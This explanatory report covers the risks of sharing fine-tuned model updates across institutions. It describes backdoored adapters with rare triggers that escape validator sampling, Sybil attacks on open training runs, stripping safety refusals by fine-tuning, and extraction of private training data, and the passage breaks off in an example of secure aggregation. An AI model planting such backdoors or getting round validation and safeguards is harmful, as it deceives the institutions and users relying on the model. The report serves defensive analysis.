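# Security and safety risks of sharing model improvements across institutions and borders

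## What is shared, and what sharing it safely would mean

A model improvement is a change to the internal numbers of a trained AI model that makes it better at some task. Institutions increasingly share these changes without sharing the data or computing systems used to produce them. A hospital, for instance, can train a model on its patient records and send out the resulting changes without sending the records.

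*Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), a commentary from the American policy institute RAND, proposes that Australia and trusted partners train models together against cyber incidents, disinformation and threats to financial security, without exchanging raw data. Three US national laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have already trained a prototype language model this way, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. Such schemes rest on the claim that institutions can share changes to a model securely and that the resulting model still meets safety standards. Whether that claim holds depends first on what exactly the institutions share.

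### Weights and updates

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, the computer multiplies the incoming numbers by large tables, or matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the model gives better outputs. Someone who has the weights and knows the model's design can run the model, so sharing a change to the weights is enough to share an improvement.

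Write W₀ for one weight matrix of the base model, the model that both sides already hold, and W₁ for the same matrix after further training (fine-tuning). The update is the difference between them:

ΔW = W₁ − W₀

The recipient adds ΔW to W₀ to get W₁. Because an update is the difference between two sets of weights, its effect is known only for the base model it came from. A recipient who adds it to another version of that model gets a model that nobody has trained or tested.

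The contributor, meaning the party that makes the update, can send it in several forms. The plainest is the complete set of new weights, which works even for a recipient without the base model. A weight difference consists of ΔW for every matrix. It has as many entries as the model itself, and anyone with the base model can turn full weights into a difference, or back again, by subtracting or adding. (A weight difference can also carry a skill into a related model, which bears on whether a capability may leave the institution.)

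An adapter is far smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W₀ untouched and trained two thin matrices whose product is the change:

ΔW = B × A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. Training starts with B at zero, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Hu and colleagues multiply BA by a constant, α/r, that sets how strongly the adapter acts. The recipient needs α as well as the two matrices, since a different value gives a different model.

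A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 16 matrix, B, and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, A, which together have 131,072 weights, or 128 times fewer. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4, adapted only two kinds of matrix and cut the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By their count, one copy of GPT-3 and a hundred adapters take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take up 35 terabytes.

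A small adapter file can have a large effect. Multiplied out, the rank-16 adapter is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that can alter all 16.8 million weights, though only in a restricted pattern. The same change can also be stored as different numbers. Multiplying B by any invertible 16 by 16 matrix and A by that matrix's inverse changes the numbers in the file but leaves the product of B and A, and therefore the model's behaviour, the same. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hidden behaviour is hard to see by inspecting LoRA weights directly.

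Recipients can keep an adapter as a separate file, or add it to the base weights and subtract it later. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, the engineer Dean Wampler discussed a versioned history of contributions that would let a consortium roll back a single one. He was speaking at a May 2026 planning workshop for Project Tapestry, a cross-border training effort. Subtraction restores the old weights exactly only if nobody has trained the model further, because later training builds on the unwanted update.

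Federated learning produces a steady stream of updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the changes in the weights to a central server. The server combines the changes, commonly by averaging, and sends everyone the new version for the next round. The project page for *Project Tapestry*, run by the non-profit coalition AI Alliance, reports a pilot, completed on 1 September 2026, in which four sites in three countries exchanged only weights. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. This is the project's own account of a first trial, but if the pattern holds, good results require frequent exchange, and each exchange adds another update that somebody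 has to check.

### Who passes updates to whom

In a closed consortium, a fixed list of members exchanges updates under an agreement. The three US laboratories put their rules for data management and weight transfer in a single memorandum of understanding. According to Homeland Security Newswire, their software averages the three sets of weights after each pass through the training data and sends the result back for the next pass. The coordinator, the party that combines or distributes updates, normally sees each member's weights. Members see the combined model, but see one another's updates only if the rules allow it. No member sees another's data, and outsiders should see nothing.

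A consortium can also span jurisdictions. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) describes a trial in which BharatGen, an Indian government-backed model developer, trained jointly with Monash University in Australia while each side's data stayed in its home country. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity, finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner, so the two sites did not influence each other equally despite being equal members.

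A public model hub is a website where anyone can upload and download models and adapters. Hugging Face, the best known, hosts hundreds of thousands of community adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes users who merge these adapters into base models and deploy the result, often after only a quick sanity check. Everyone can see the adapter file, including people who want to study it for weaknesses, and the uploader has little idea who applies it. Downloaders can see the weights and whatever description the uploader wrote, but not the training data or the training itself. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) concludes that users often have to vet the adapter file itself.

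An open training run is joint training over the internet that anyone may join without prior approval. Participants need the current model to train it, so the model is in effect public throughout. The coordinator sees every contribution but may know nothing about its author beyond an account name. For example, under the plan for Fedem, a small volunteer project in Hasgeek's *Open Source AI Hackathon 2024*, volunteers train adapters on their own machines and upload them, and the administrators evaluate the adapters before merging them into the shared model.

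The simplest arrangement is a transfer between two parties, such as when a specialist firm fine-tunes a model for a foreign client. The client sees the whole update and the firm keeps its data. No coordinator combines the update with others, so a bad update isn't diluted, and no third party reviews it unless the contract provides for a review. After delivery, the firm usually can't track the file, which the client can copy or pass on.

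The worked figures use a hypothetical consortium of ten hospitals, universities and public laboratories in four countries, split three, three, two and two. All ten hold the same open-weight base model, whose weights anyone can download, and they exchange rank-16 adapters. The base model has 32 layers, and each adapter covers two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in every layer, so an adapter contains 64 × 131,072 = 8,388,608 numbers, or about 17 megabytes at two bytes each. If every member sends its adapter to the nine others, one round takes 90 deliveries, 74 of which cross a border.

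### The claim in four parts

"Secure" and "safe" cover several promises here, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest. The claim becomes testable once it is split up:

1. The update is what its maker sent.
2. It reveals nothing it should not.
3. It reaches only those meant to have it.
4. The updated model meets the safety standard, that is, the tests and limits that the parties fixed in advance.

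Cryptography is good at detecting whether a file has changed in transit. A valid signature ties the file to a key, but it gives no assurance that the key's holder trained the model well or had good intentions.

Promoters tend to make their biggest promises about confidentiality. The AI Alliance's guiding principle for Project Tapestry is that architecture has to protect participants' sovereignty because trust alone cannot, and in its design sensitive data never leaves the participant's site. This does not establish how much of the data someone could work out from the weights that do leave. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues' introduction to federated learning presents updates as free of private or personal information, but their list of threats, which is the better guide, includes data and gradient leakage. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) also counts risks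 to data privacy among the method's trade-offs.

Control over who receives an update means little on a public hub, where anyone can download it. In a consortium, that control depends on how every recipient handles the file. If nine institutions hold a copy, carelessness at any one of them can expose it.

The safety standard applies to the model after the update, so inspecting the update file alone cannot show whether the model complies. The result also depends on the choice of test. AI Alliance reports that in the Project Tapestry pilot, further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. Testing with questionnaires alone would have detected a change that users would hardly have noticed.

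Suppose the invented consortium requires that an updated model comply with at most 20 of 1,000 fixed harmful requests. The base model complies with 12. One of the hospitals trains an adapter on discharge letters so that the model summarises them better, then signs the file and encrypts it for the nine other members. The file arrives intact, no outsider obtains a copy, and nobody can recover a patient's details from it. But the training has also made the model less likely to refuse, and it now complies with 90 of the requests. The updated model is unsafe even though the transfer was secure and no one attacked it. Suppose instead that the adapter doesn't affect refusals and the count stays at 12, but a technician puts the file on an unprotected server. The updated model is within the limit, but the transfer has failed because a stranger copies the file.

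### Poisoning and backdoors

The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines most of the terms needed to describe attacks. Poisoning is interference with a model during training. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning the attacker controls the model's weights. A hostile contributor can do either, because it chooses its own data and can directly write the numbers it submits. An honest contributor is also exposed to data poisoning through material it collected from elsewhere, and may then unknowingly sign and send a corrupted update.

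A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose trigger is a small square of white pixels. In a language model, the trigger might be an unusual phrase. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because a common one would disturb the model's ordinary work and arouse suspicion.

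Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the hidden behaviour appears. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) pairs this with clean accuracy, the model's performance on unmodified inputs, because a successful backdoor leaves that figure almost unchanged. Suppose a member of the invented consortium shares a backdoored adapter. With the adapter installed, the model still answers 84% of ordinary medical questions correctly, but it gives the attacker's chosen answer to 480 of 500 questions that contain the trigger, an attack success rate of 96%. The file has a valid signature and went only to the nine other members. The model also complies with no more than 12 of the 1,000 harmful requests, none of which contains the trigger.

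## Deciding who may contribute and who may receive

Institutions that share model updates have to choose whose updates to accept and whom to send them to. If a consortium accepts updates from the wrong member, it can often repair the mistake by expelling the member, refusing its later updates and perhaps returning to an earlier version of the model. Sending an update to the wrong recipient usually can't be undone, because the recipient already has the file.

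There are three main ways to decide who may contribute and receive model improvements. Known institutions can sign a contract that establishes who is liable if something goes wrong. An organisation can vet applicants for evidence of who they are and give different groups different levels of access. Or a project can let anyone join and, before using each contribution, have software score whether it improves the model on a sample of text. A careful attacker could sign the contract, pass the vetting and submit an update that scores well.

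### Consortia of known institutions

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS), led by the University of Pennsylvania, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, in medical scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, report results from 71 sites on six continents, which held 6,314 cases. The shared model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target, and 23% better at outlining the tumour's full extent.

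The hospitals kept their scans and exchanged model updates through an open-source software library. *OpenFL*, a paper about that library, presents this arrangement as a way around legal, privacy and data-ownership obstacles. The arrangement protects patient data, but the accuracy gains came from cooperating hospitals, so they don't show what a hostile or hacked site could have done to the model.

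A follow-up competition came closer to a safety test. Its organisers ran outlining models on data at 32 institutions, and *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports that the models did well on average but failed on particular kinds of data. An average can easily hide such failures. If a model scored 0.90 at 31 institutions and 0.40 at the other, its mean would still be 0.88.

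In MELLODDY, ten competing pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a shared model to predict how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, each company kept its data on its own servers, which exchanged only secure updates of the model's parameters. Similarities between the companies' compounds were also sensitive, so nobody could compute a full comparison across the partners. A coordinator that can't compare the members' data has little evidence for distinguishing an unusual but honest update from a corrupted one.

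The benefit was small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the shared training data at more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds. All ten companies' models improved, closing 4% of the gap to a perfect score on one measure and 2% on another. By the first measure, a company whose own model scored 0.70 would have reached about 0.71. A rival could cancel a gain of that size without attracting much notice, and the published gains don't show whether the partners would have caught it.

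Drug companies are continuing to share model improvements. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes FAITE, a pilot among five companies that covers biologic drugs such as antibodies, and TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models and in return trains those models on their data. Lilly therefore both coordinates the exchange and decides who may join, and companies that want access to the models have to contribute.

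Contracts work best against members with a reputation, a licence or future business to lose. They are much weaker against an intruder who takes over a member's account, and they can't stop an honest member from passing on an update that someone else has poisoned.

### Scoring updates from strangers

A project that admits strangers has no contract with them, so it has to judge the updates they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Anyone could join without approval, though each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In every round, participants trained their copies of the model for about 20 minutes and uploaded compressed updates.

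A mechanism called Gauntlet decided which updates went into the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) had introduced it a year earlier for a model with 1.2 billion weights. A computer called a validator scores the peers and posts the scores on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that pays peers in its own currency.

The validator first checks many peers using tests that take little compute. In the 2025 version, an update fails if it arrives outside a set time window or has the wrong format. Each peer also sends two values from each of its weight tables. The validator compares these with its own copy to estimate how many steps the peer has fallen behind, and the peer fails if the estimate is more than three. Each failure multiplies part of the peer's score by 0.75, so five in a row cut that part to about 24% of its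 starting value.

Next, the validator tries out some of the updates. It measures the model's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text, before and after applying a single peer's update:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current set of weights, Δ the peer's update, D a random sample of training text and β a small scaling factor. Peers send the change with its sign reversed, so βΔ is subtracted. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the update scores 0.004. An update that makes predictions worse gets a negative score.

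The validator repeats the test on text that it assigned to that peer for the round. If the peer trained on its assigned text, its update should improve the model more on that text than on random text. There should be no such difference if the peer copied someone else's update, or registered twice and sent the same file both times. Gauntlet keeps a running average of these comparisons, and in the Covenant-72B run a peer whose update improved the model more on random text received a negative score.

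Loss scores fluctuate between rounds even when a peer doesn't change its method. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested peers against one another and uses OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, to build a rating over many rounds. A peer's final score is this rating multiplied by the running average.

The highest scorers' updates go into the model. Covenant-72B used at most 20 per round. On average 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 got in, so Gauntlet left out about three in ten. It also rescaled each update relative to the median size, so that a single huge one could not swamp the rest. (Averaging rules designed to withstand hostile contributors go further.)

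The ratings save a lot of computing, but a peer could exploit them by behaving well for weeks and then sending a harmful update. In the 2025 run, the validators could compare only five peers per round while combining updates from fifteen, so they accepted most updates based on the fast checks and the peer's past record. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a single bad submission could do damage before Gauntlet lowered the peer's score, and that the scoring might miss some malicious behaviour.

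A backdoor can escape validation because the validator is unlikely to sample a document containing its trigger phrase. If the phrase appears in one of every million documents and the validator samples 1,000, the chance that the sample contains it is about 0.1%. An attacker can also choose a phrase that never appears in the training text. The rest of the update can be legitimate, useful training that earns a high score.

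The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues also compared the two on tests of reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. These results show that strangers can train a competitive model together, but a model with a backdoor could have scored just as well. The simulations in the 2025 paper tested a peer with extra data and a peer that had fallen three steps behind, but did not test a peer attempting sabotage.

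### One party posing as many

Open projects depend on no single participant having much influence. One party can gain outsized influence if it can register under many names. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by Microsoft researcher John Douceur, gave this attack its name.

Douceur considered a system with no central authority to certify identities. Such a system can tell participants apart only by making each one prove that it has some limited resource, such as computing power. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as at least ρ participants, rounded down. The tests must also be simultaneous, or the attacker can reuse the same machines for each identity. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, one attacker can always pose as several participants, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are and how well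 they coordinate.

Gauntlet's deadlines and assigned texts require every peer to do its own training within the round, so an attacker needs more computing power for each extra identity. A rich attacker can afford this. Someone with 40 B200 processors could run five peers of the minimum size, and if all five were among 17 selected in a round, they would supply 29% of the average.

The reward formula in the 2025 version discourages splitting because it squares each peer's score (measured from the lowest score) before dividing up the tokens. If scores rose in proportion to processing power, one peer with ten processors would earn 10² = 100 units, while ten peers with one processor each would earn 10 × 1² = 10. This deters only people who want the tokens. Selected peers count equally in the average, so an attacker who wants to influence the model does better with ten selected identities than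 with one.

Requiring a stake is another way to make identities expensive. Bittensor's validators must put up tokens that they can lose if they behave dishonestly. But in the 2025 run, the validator with the largest stake supplied both the saved copies of the model and the list of selected peers. An attacker with enough money might achieve more by buying that position than by running dozens of peers.

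It is hard to know how many people took part in the Covenant-72B run. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 peers and treat this as a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, since an identity can change hands. But one party can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that screens machines before they can join. The company Pluralis Research built the system and used it between May and June 2026 to train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 330 contributors' machines. A central service, the Authorizer, checks whether a machine is fast enough, runs an unmodified copy of the software and is reachable by the others. Everyone has to log in first, so the operator can bar an individual machine or a whole account.

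The Authorizer then issues a signed credential that ties the machine's identity to a cryptographic key and an expiry date. Other machines can check the signature themselves, and they require proof that the machine presenting the credential holds the key, so a stolen copy is useless on its own. Credentials expire quickly, so the operator can remove a participant by not renewing its credential.

This supplies the central authority that Douceur said was missing, but only for accounts. Unless the operator ties each account to a verified person or company, an attacker can open several. Machines at 612 internet addresses applied and 208 got in at least once, but these figures barely test the screening, because 89% of the 3.3 million rejected requests failed because the run was full. Fewer than 0.5% failed for reasons such as a modified or outdated program or an unreachable machine.

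Pluralis also limited what contributors could do. It split the model into seven consecutive stages, kept the first and last on its own machines, and let contributors work only on the five in between. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages. These restrictions probably did more for security than the entry checks, though Avraham and colleagues tested the averaging by cutting machines off mid-exchange, which simulates a dropped connection rather than sabotage. Both teams call their projects permissionless, but strangers had far less power in Agora than in Covenant-72B.

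### Where vetting fails

AI companies already vet the customers who receive access to their most capable models. According to an analysis by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic briefly suspended access to Fable and Mythos, two models known for their cyber capabilities, in June 2026 to comply with a directive from the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions, and individual companies went back to deciding which customers were a security risk.

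AI companies differ on who may use their models. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong, under terms that forbid customers to train rival models on its models' outputs. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong. An applicant that one company rejects may therefore get similar capabilities from another.

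Ownership is harder to check than location. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent obtained AI services from OpenAI and Google. The US Department of Defense lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but that list restricts what the department may buy. Export law did not extend restrictions on the parents to subsidiaries buying AI services, so the parents could legally get access through Singapore.

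False accounts are another way around access controls. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs for distillation, which amounts to a Sybil attack by a recipient.

Governments had the same problem with spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries added it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on controlling exports of arms and dual-use technology, and vendors responded by setting up subsidiaries in places with looser rules. The Atlantic Council recommends that AI sellers find out who ultimately owns each reseller and business customer, and that export authorities keep track of the people behind restricted companies, who often reappear at new ones. These checks would make evasion harder, but they depend on ownership records that some jurisdictions don't collect or publish.

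A research consortium can have the same gap on a smaller scale. Suppose a university in the invented consortium has a spin-off company that is majority-owned from a fifth country, and the company's staff use the university's servers. The adapters would then reach an organisation that nobody has assessed, even though the consortium has vetted the university and its list of ten members is accurate. The agreement would have to cover affiliates, contractors and everyone else with access to the files. It should also stop affiliates from counting as separate members. If one institution registered three of its laboratories as additional members, it would hold four of 13 seats, and its share of an equally weighted average would rise from 10% to 31%.

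### What happens after the weights are handed over

A company that runs its model as a service can correct a vetting mistake by cutting off access, as OpenAI did when it suspended some Alibaba-affiliated users it suspected of distillation. A consortium that has sent out weights can complain, sue or withhold the next update, but the recipient can keep using and copying the weights it already has.

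The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. If each of the nine institutions that receive an adapter has a 2% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, within a year and about 60% over five years. The 2% is invented, but the calculation illustrates why sharing with a group can be risky even when each recipient is unlikely to leak the adapter.

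One option is never to give anyone the complete model. Each contributor to Agora held only one of the seven stages. Even someone with machines in all five stages open to contributors would have had only 20 of the model's 32 layers, without the first or last layers. Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever possesses the full weights fairly describes the contributors' position, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and could have assembled the model. The design also doesn't help a hospital that needs to run the updated model on its own computers.

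A recipient with complete weights can also remove the model's safeguards. A model learns in training to refuse harmful requests, and the result is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Further training can undo it. The recipient needs no permission from the developer for this and can do it on a private machine, where nobody will notice. (The same loss can happen by accident during ordinary fine-tuning.)

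Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker's fine-tuning while training the model and adjusted the weights so that the attack would achieve little. The resulting models resisted many of the attacks tested. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined this defence and another one, and found that modest changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat them. A recipient can keep trying new attacks for as long as it likes, so a developer cannot test them all.

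Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. They showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard in open weights can last. However, the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

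Filtering pretraining data also offers less protection when institutions share updates, because an update can teach the model what was filtered out. A contributor with enough specialised text could train an adapter that restores the missing knowledge and send it to everyone. A consortium that uses a base model trained by someone else can't filter the pretraining data itself, so it can only choose a model whose developer did.

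### The case for openness

Restricting access also shuts out people who might find problems. The Covenant-72B project published its finished model and intermediate versions under a licence that lets anyone use them. If a peer slipped a backdoor past Gauntlet, outsiders can search for it for years, and the intermediate versions may help them work out when it was introduced. Retests like that of Qi and colleagues also require models that independent researchers can fine-tune. Nobody outside a closed consortium can inspect or fine-tune its model, and the members may have neither the staff nor the incentive to do so.

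Openness can also improve the model. In the 2025 Gauntlet run, the loss at first fell faster than in a conventional comparison run. Lidin and colleagues took this as a sign that the rewards had led peers to process more data or tune their methods. In medicine, a strict admission rule can exclude the hospitals whose patients differ most from everyone else's, and the FeTS competition suggests that models fail on such unfamiliar data. But open entry does not guarantee wide participation. Few people own eight B200 processors, and Agora, which was built for consumer graphics cards, had room for only about 60 contributors at a time.

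How much a restriction achieves depends on what is already public. Anyone can download the invented consortium's base model and train away its safeguards, so limiting an adapter for summarising discharge letters to ten members would prevent very little misuse of that kind. A better reason to restrict the adapter is that it might reveal information about the patients in those letters.

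## Keeping private training data out of an update

An adapter trained on discharge letters contains no letters, but the letters determined the numbers in it. For a layer with inputs Y (one row for each token), weights W and outputs Z, training works out how to change W by computing a gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss L:

∂L/∂W = Yᵀ × ∂L/∂Z

The last term measures how each output affects the loss. Multiplying it by Yᵀ (Y with its rows and columns swapped) makes the gradient a mixture of the layer's inputs, and in the first layer those inputs encode the training text. An update combines many small steps based on such gradients.

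Attackers can use these traces in several ways. Reconstruction works back from a gradient to the text that produced it. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Verbatim extraction prompts the updated model until it reproduces a training passage. Reconstruction requires access to gradients, which usually only the coordinator has, but anyone who holds the finished update can try the other two.

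### How much an adapter can hold

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much adapters can store by training them on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. For example, if the trained model could encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter had stored the other 604. Tan and colleagues added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped growing. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning.

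In the invented consortium, the rank-16 adapter for a single matrix has 131,072 numbers. At 2.0 to 3.4 bits per number, it could hold about 33 to 56 kilobytes. The complete adapter covers 64 matrices and could hold 2.1 to 3.6 megabytes, enough for roughly 2,100 to 3,600 discharge letters if each compresses to one kilobyte.

These figures limit how much the adapter could reveal, because nobody can get more information about the letters out of it than training put in, but they don't predict how much will leak. Ordinary training uses very little of the adapter's capacity. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million numbers on 2,000 addition problems, it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. An attacker may also be unable to retrieve what is stored. The limit is approximate, since the measured capacities were still rising when training stopped and the largest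 model tested had 1.5 billion weights. The only firm limit is the size of the file, 17 megabytes.

An adapter that stores very little information can still contain a secret. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data for another task. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. A hospital that prints the patient number on every letter would therefore put the patients with the most letters at the greatest risk, and should remove these numbers before training.

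### Reconstructing text from gradients

A coordinator can attempt reconstruction while following the rules. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, studied an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but analyses the gradients it receives. They tested their attack on Wikipedia text and Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights. The reconstructions scored above 70% on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share, even after they added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001. The same noise had reduced the scores of an earlier attack, DAGER, to almost zero, so a defence that stops current attacks may fail against later ones.

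Mixing more text into each gradient protects that text less than it used to. *SOMP* (2026) reports an attack that improves most on earlier ones when sequences are long and batches are large.

Adapters are harder to attack because their gradients contain fewer numbers. DAGER works on an adapter only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, so at rank 16 it could recover a short sentence at most. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) overcame this limit with a malicious server that sent participants a doctored base model and doctored adapter values. The server then reconstructed the participants' training text with high fidelity from the gradients they returned.

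That attack requires participants to accept a base model from the attacker without checking it. Members of the invented consortium can download the model from its original publisher instead. These attacks also start from the gradients of individual batches, and the members exchange only finished adapters, each the result of many training steps. A federated scheme that sends gradients after every batch is much more exposed.

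### Membership inference

Models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar text they haven't seen. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned adapters for Llama-2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on 8,000 to 10,000 examples and tried to distinguish 512 training examples from 512 that weren't used in training. The best attacks compared the adapted model's predictions with the base model's, as any recipient of an adapter can do. The comparison helps separate what the adapter learned from what the base model already knew.

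After three passes through the data, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions, 0.765 on news and 0.721 on chatbot conversations. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training example higher than a random example that was not in the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. After ten passes, the AUC approached 1, which is a good reason to avoid overtraining an adapter.

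An attack with an AUC of 0.775 can rarely show for certain that a particular person's record was in the training data. Suppose an insurer has the records of 80,000 patients and knows that a hospital trained on 8,000 of them. An attack of about this quality might flag 70% of the training patients and 30% of the rest, or 5,600 patients correctly and 21,600 falsely. About one flag in five would be right, compared with one in ten if the insurer chose at random. The insurer also needs the text of a record to test it. But if an HIV clinic trained the adapter, even a likely match would reveal something the insurer shouldn't know.

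How much an adapter reveals about its training data depends partly on which matrices it modifies. On the news data, limiting adapters to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, lowered the best AUC from 0.765 to about 0.60. Tan and colleagues likewise found that attention adapters stored 2.03 bits per number, compared with 3.06 for adapters of about the same size elsewhere in the model. Matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 usually belong to the attention layers, so the consortium's adapters are probably less exposed than most. Ran and colleagues also lowered the AUC by up to 0.154, with little loss of quality, by using heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training.

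### Verbatim extraction

A participant in federated learning can try to extract other participants' training data without seeing their updates. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, had four participants jointly fine-tune Llama models on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Training ran for 60 rounds and used each email only once. The researchers gave the shared model the first 80% of an email and compared its continuation with the original. In the last ten rounds, a model with 1 billion weights completed 1.0% of the emails almost exactly, and a model with 13 billion completed 2.0%.

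These rates are low, and the attacker must already have most of the email. But a 1% rate across 100,000 medical letters would expose text from 1,000 of them, and the missing end of a letter may contain the diagnosis. Comparing the shared model from one round to the next increased the leakage by 13.4% for the 8-billion-weight model. Rank-32 adapters reduced leakage from the two smallest models, but those models also learned much less from the emails.

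*Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a far higher recovery rate for personal details in Chinese court documents. Five participants trained adapters together, and one of them prompted the shared model with phrases that precede names, addresses and birthdays in its own documents. The attacker recovered 22.93% of another participant's 8,870 details with 71,006 prompts, and up to 56.57% with about 3 million. It ran each prompt 15 times, so the higher figure took about 45 million attempts.

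Most of this was probably not leakage from the joint training. In one comparison, 1,801 of the details came from both the tuned and untuned models, 682 from only the tuned model, and 518 from only the untuned model. Training therefore raised the total by just 164, or 7%. Masking the details in the training data lowered the recovery rate only from 22.93% to 22.74%. The base models may have seen these public documents before, or the attack may often have guessed common names and dates. Hu and colleagues found similar rates in two models without pretraining on Chinese legal documents, which counts against earlier exposure but not against guessing. A consortium that tests its own adapter should run the same prompts on the base model.

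Some defences work only while the developer controls the model. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) adjust the probabilities from which a fine-tuned model picks each token. Their method keeps the few shifts from fine-tuning that matter most and moves the rest back towards the base model. This reduced extraction of training data with no observable loss of quality. The method suits a hospital that answers queries on its own server, but a recipient who has the adapter file can run the model without this adjustment.

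### Secure aggregation

A coordinator that averages updates needs only their sum. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, devised a protocol that gives the coordinator the sum while hiding the individual updates.

Suppose participants A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and 8 for one weight. They calculate with the numbers 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, or mask: 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 66 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

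- A sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62.
- B sends 2 − 40 + 66 = 28.
- C sends 8 − 17 − 66 = −75, which becomes 25.

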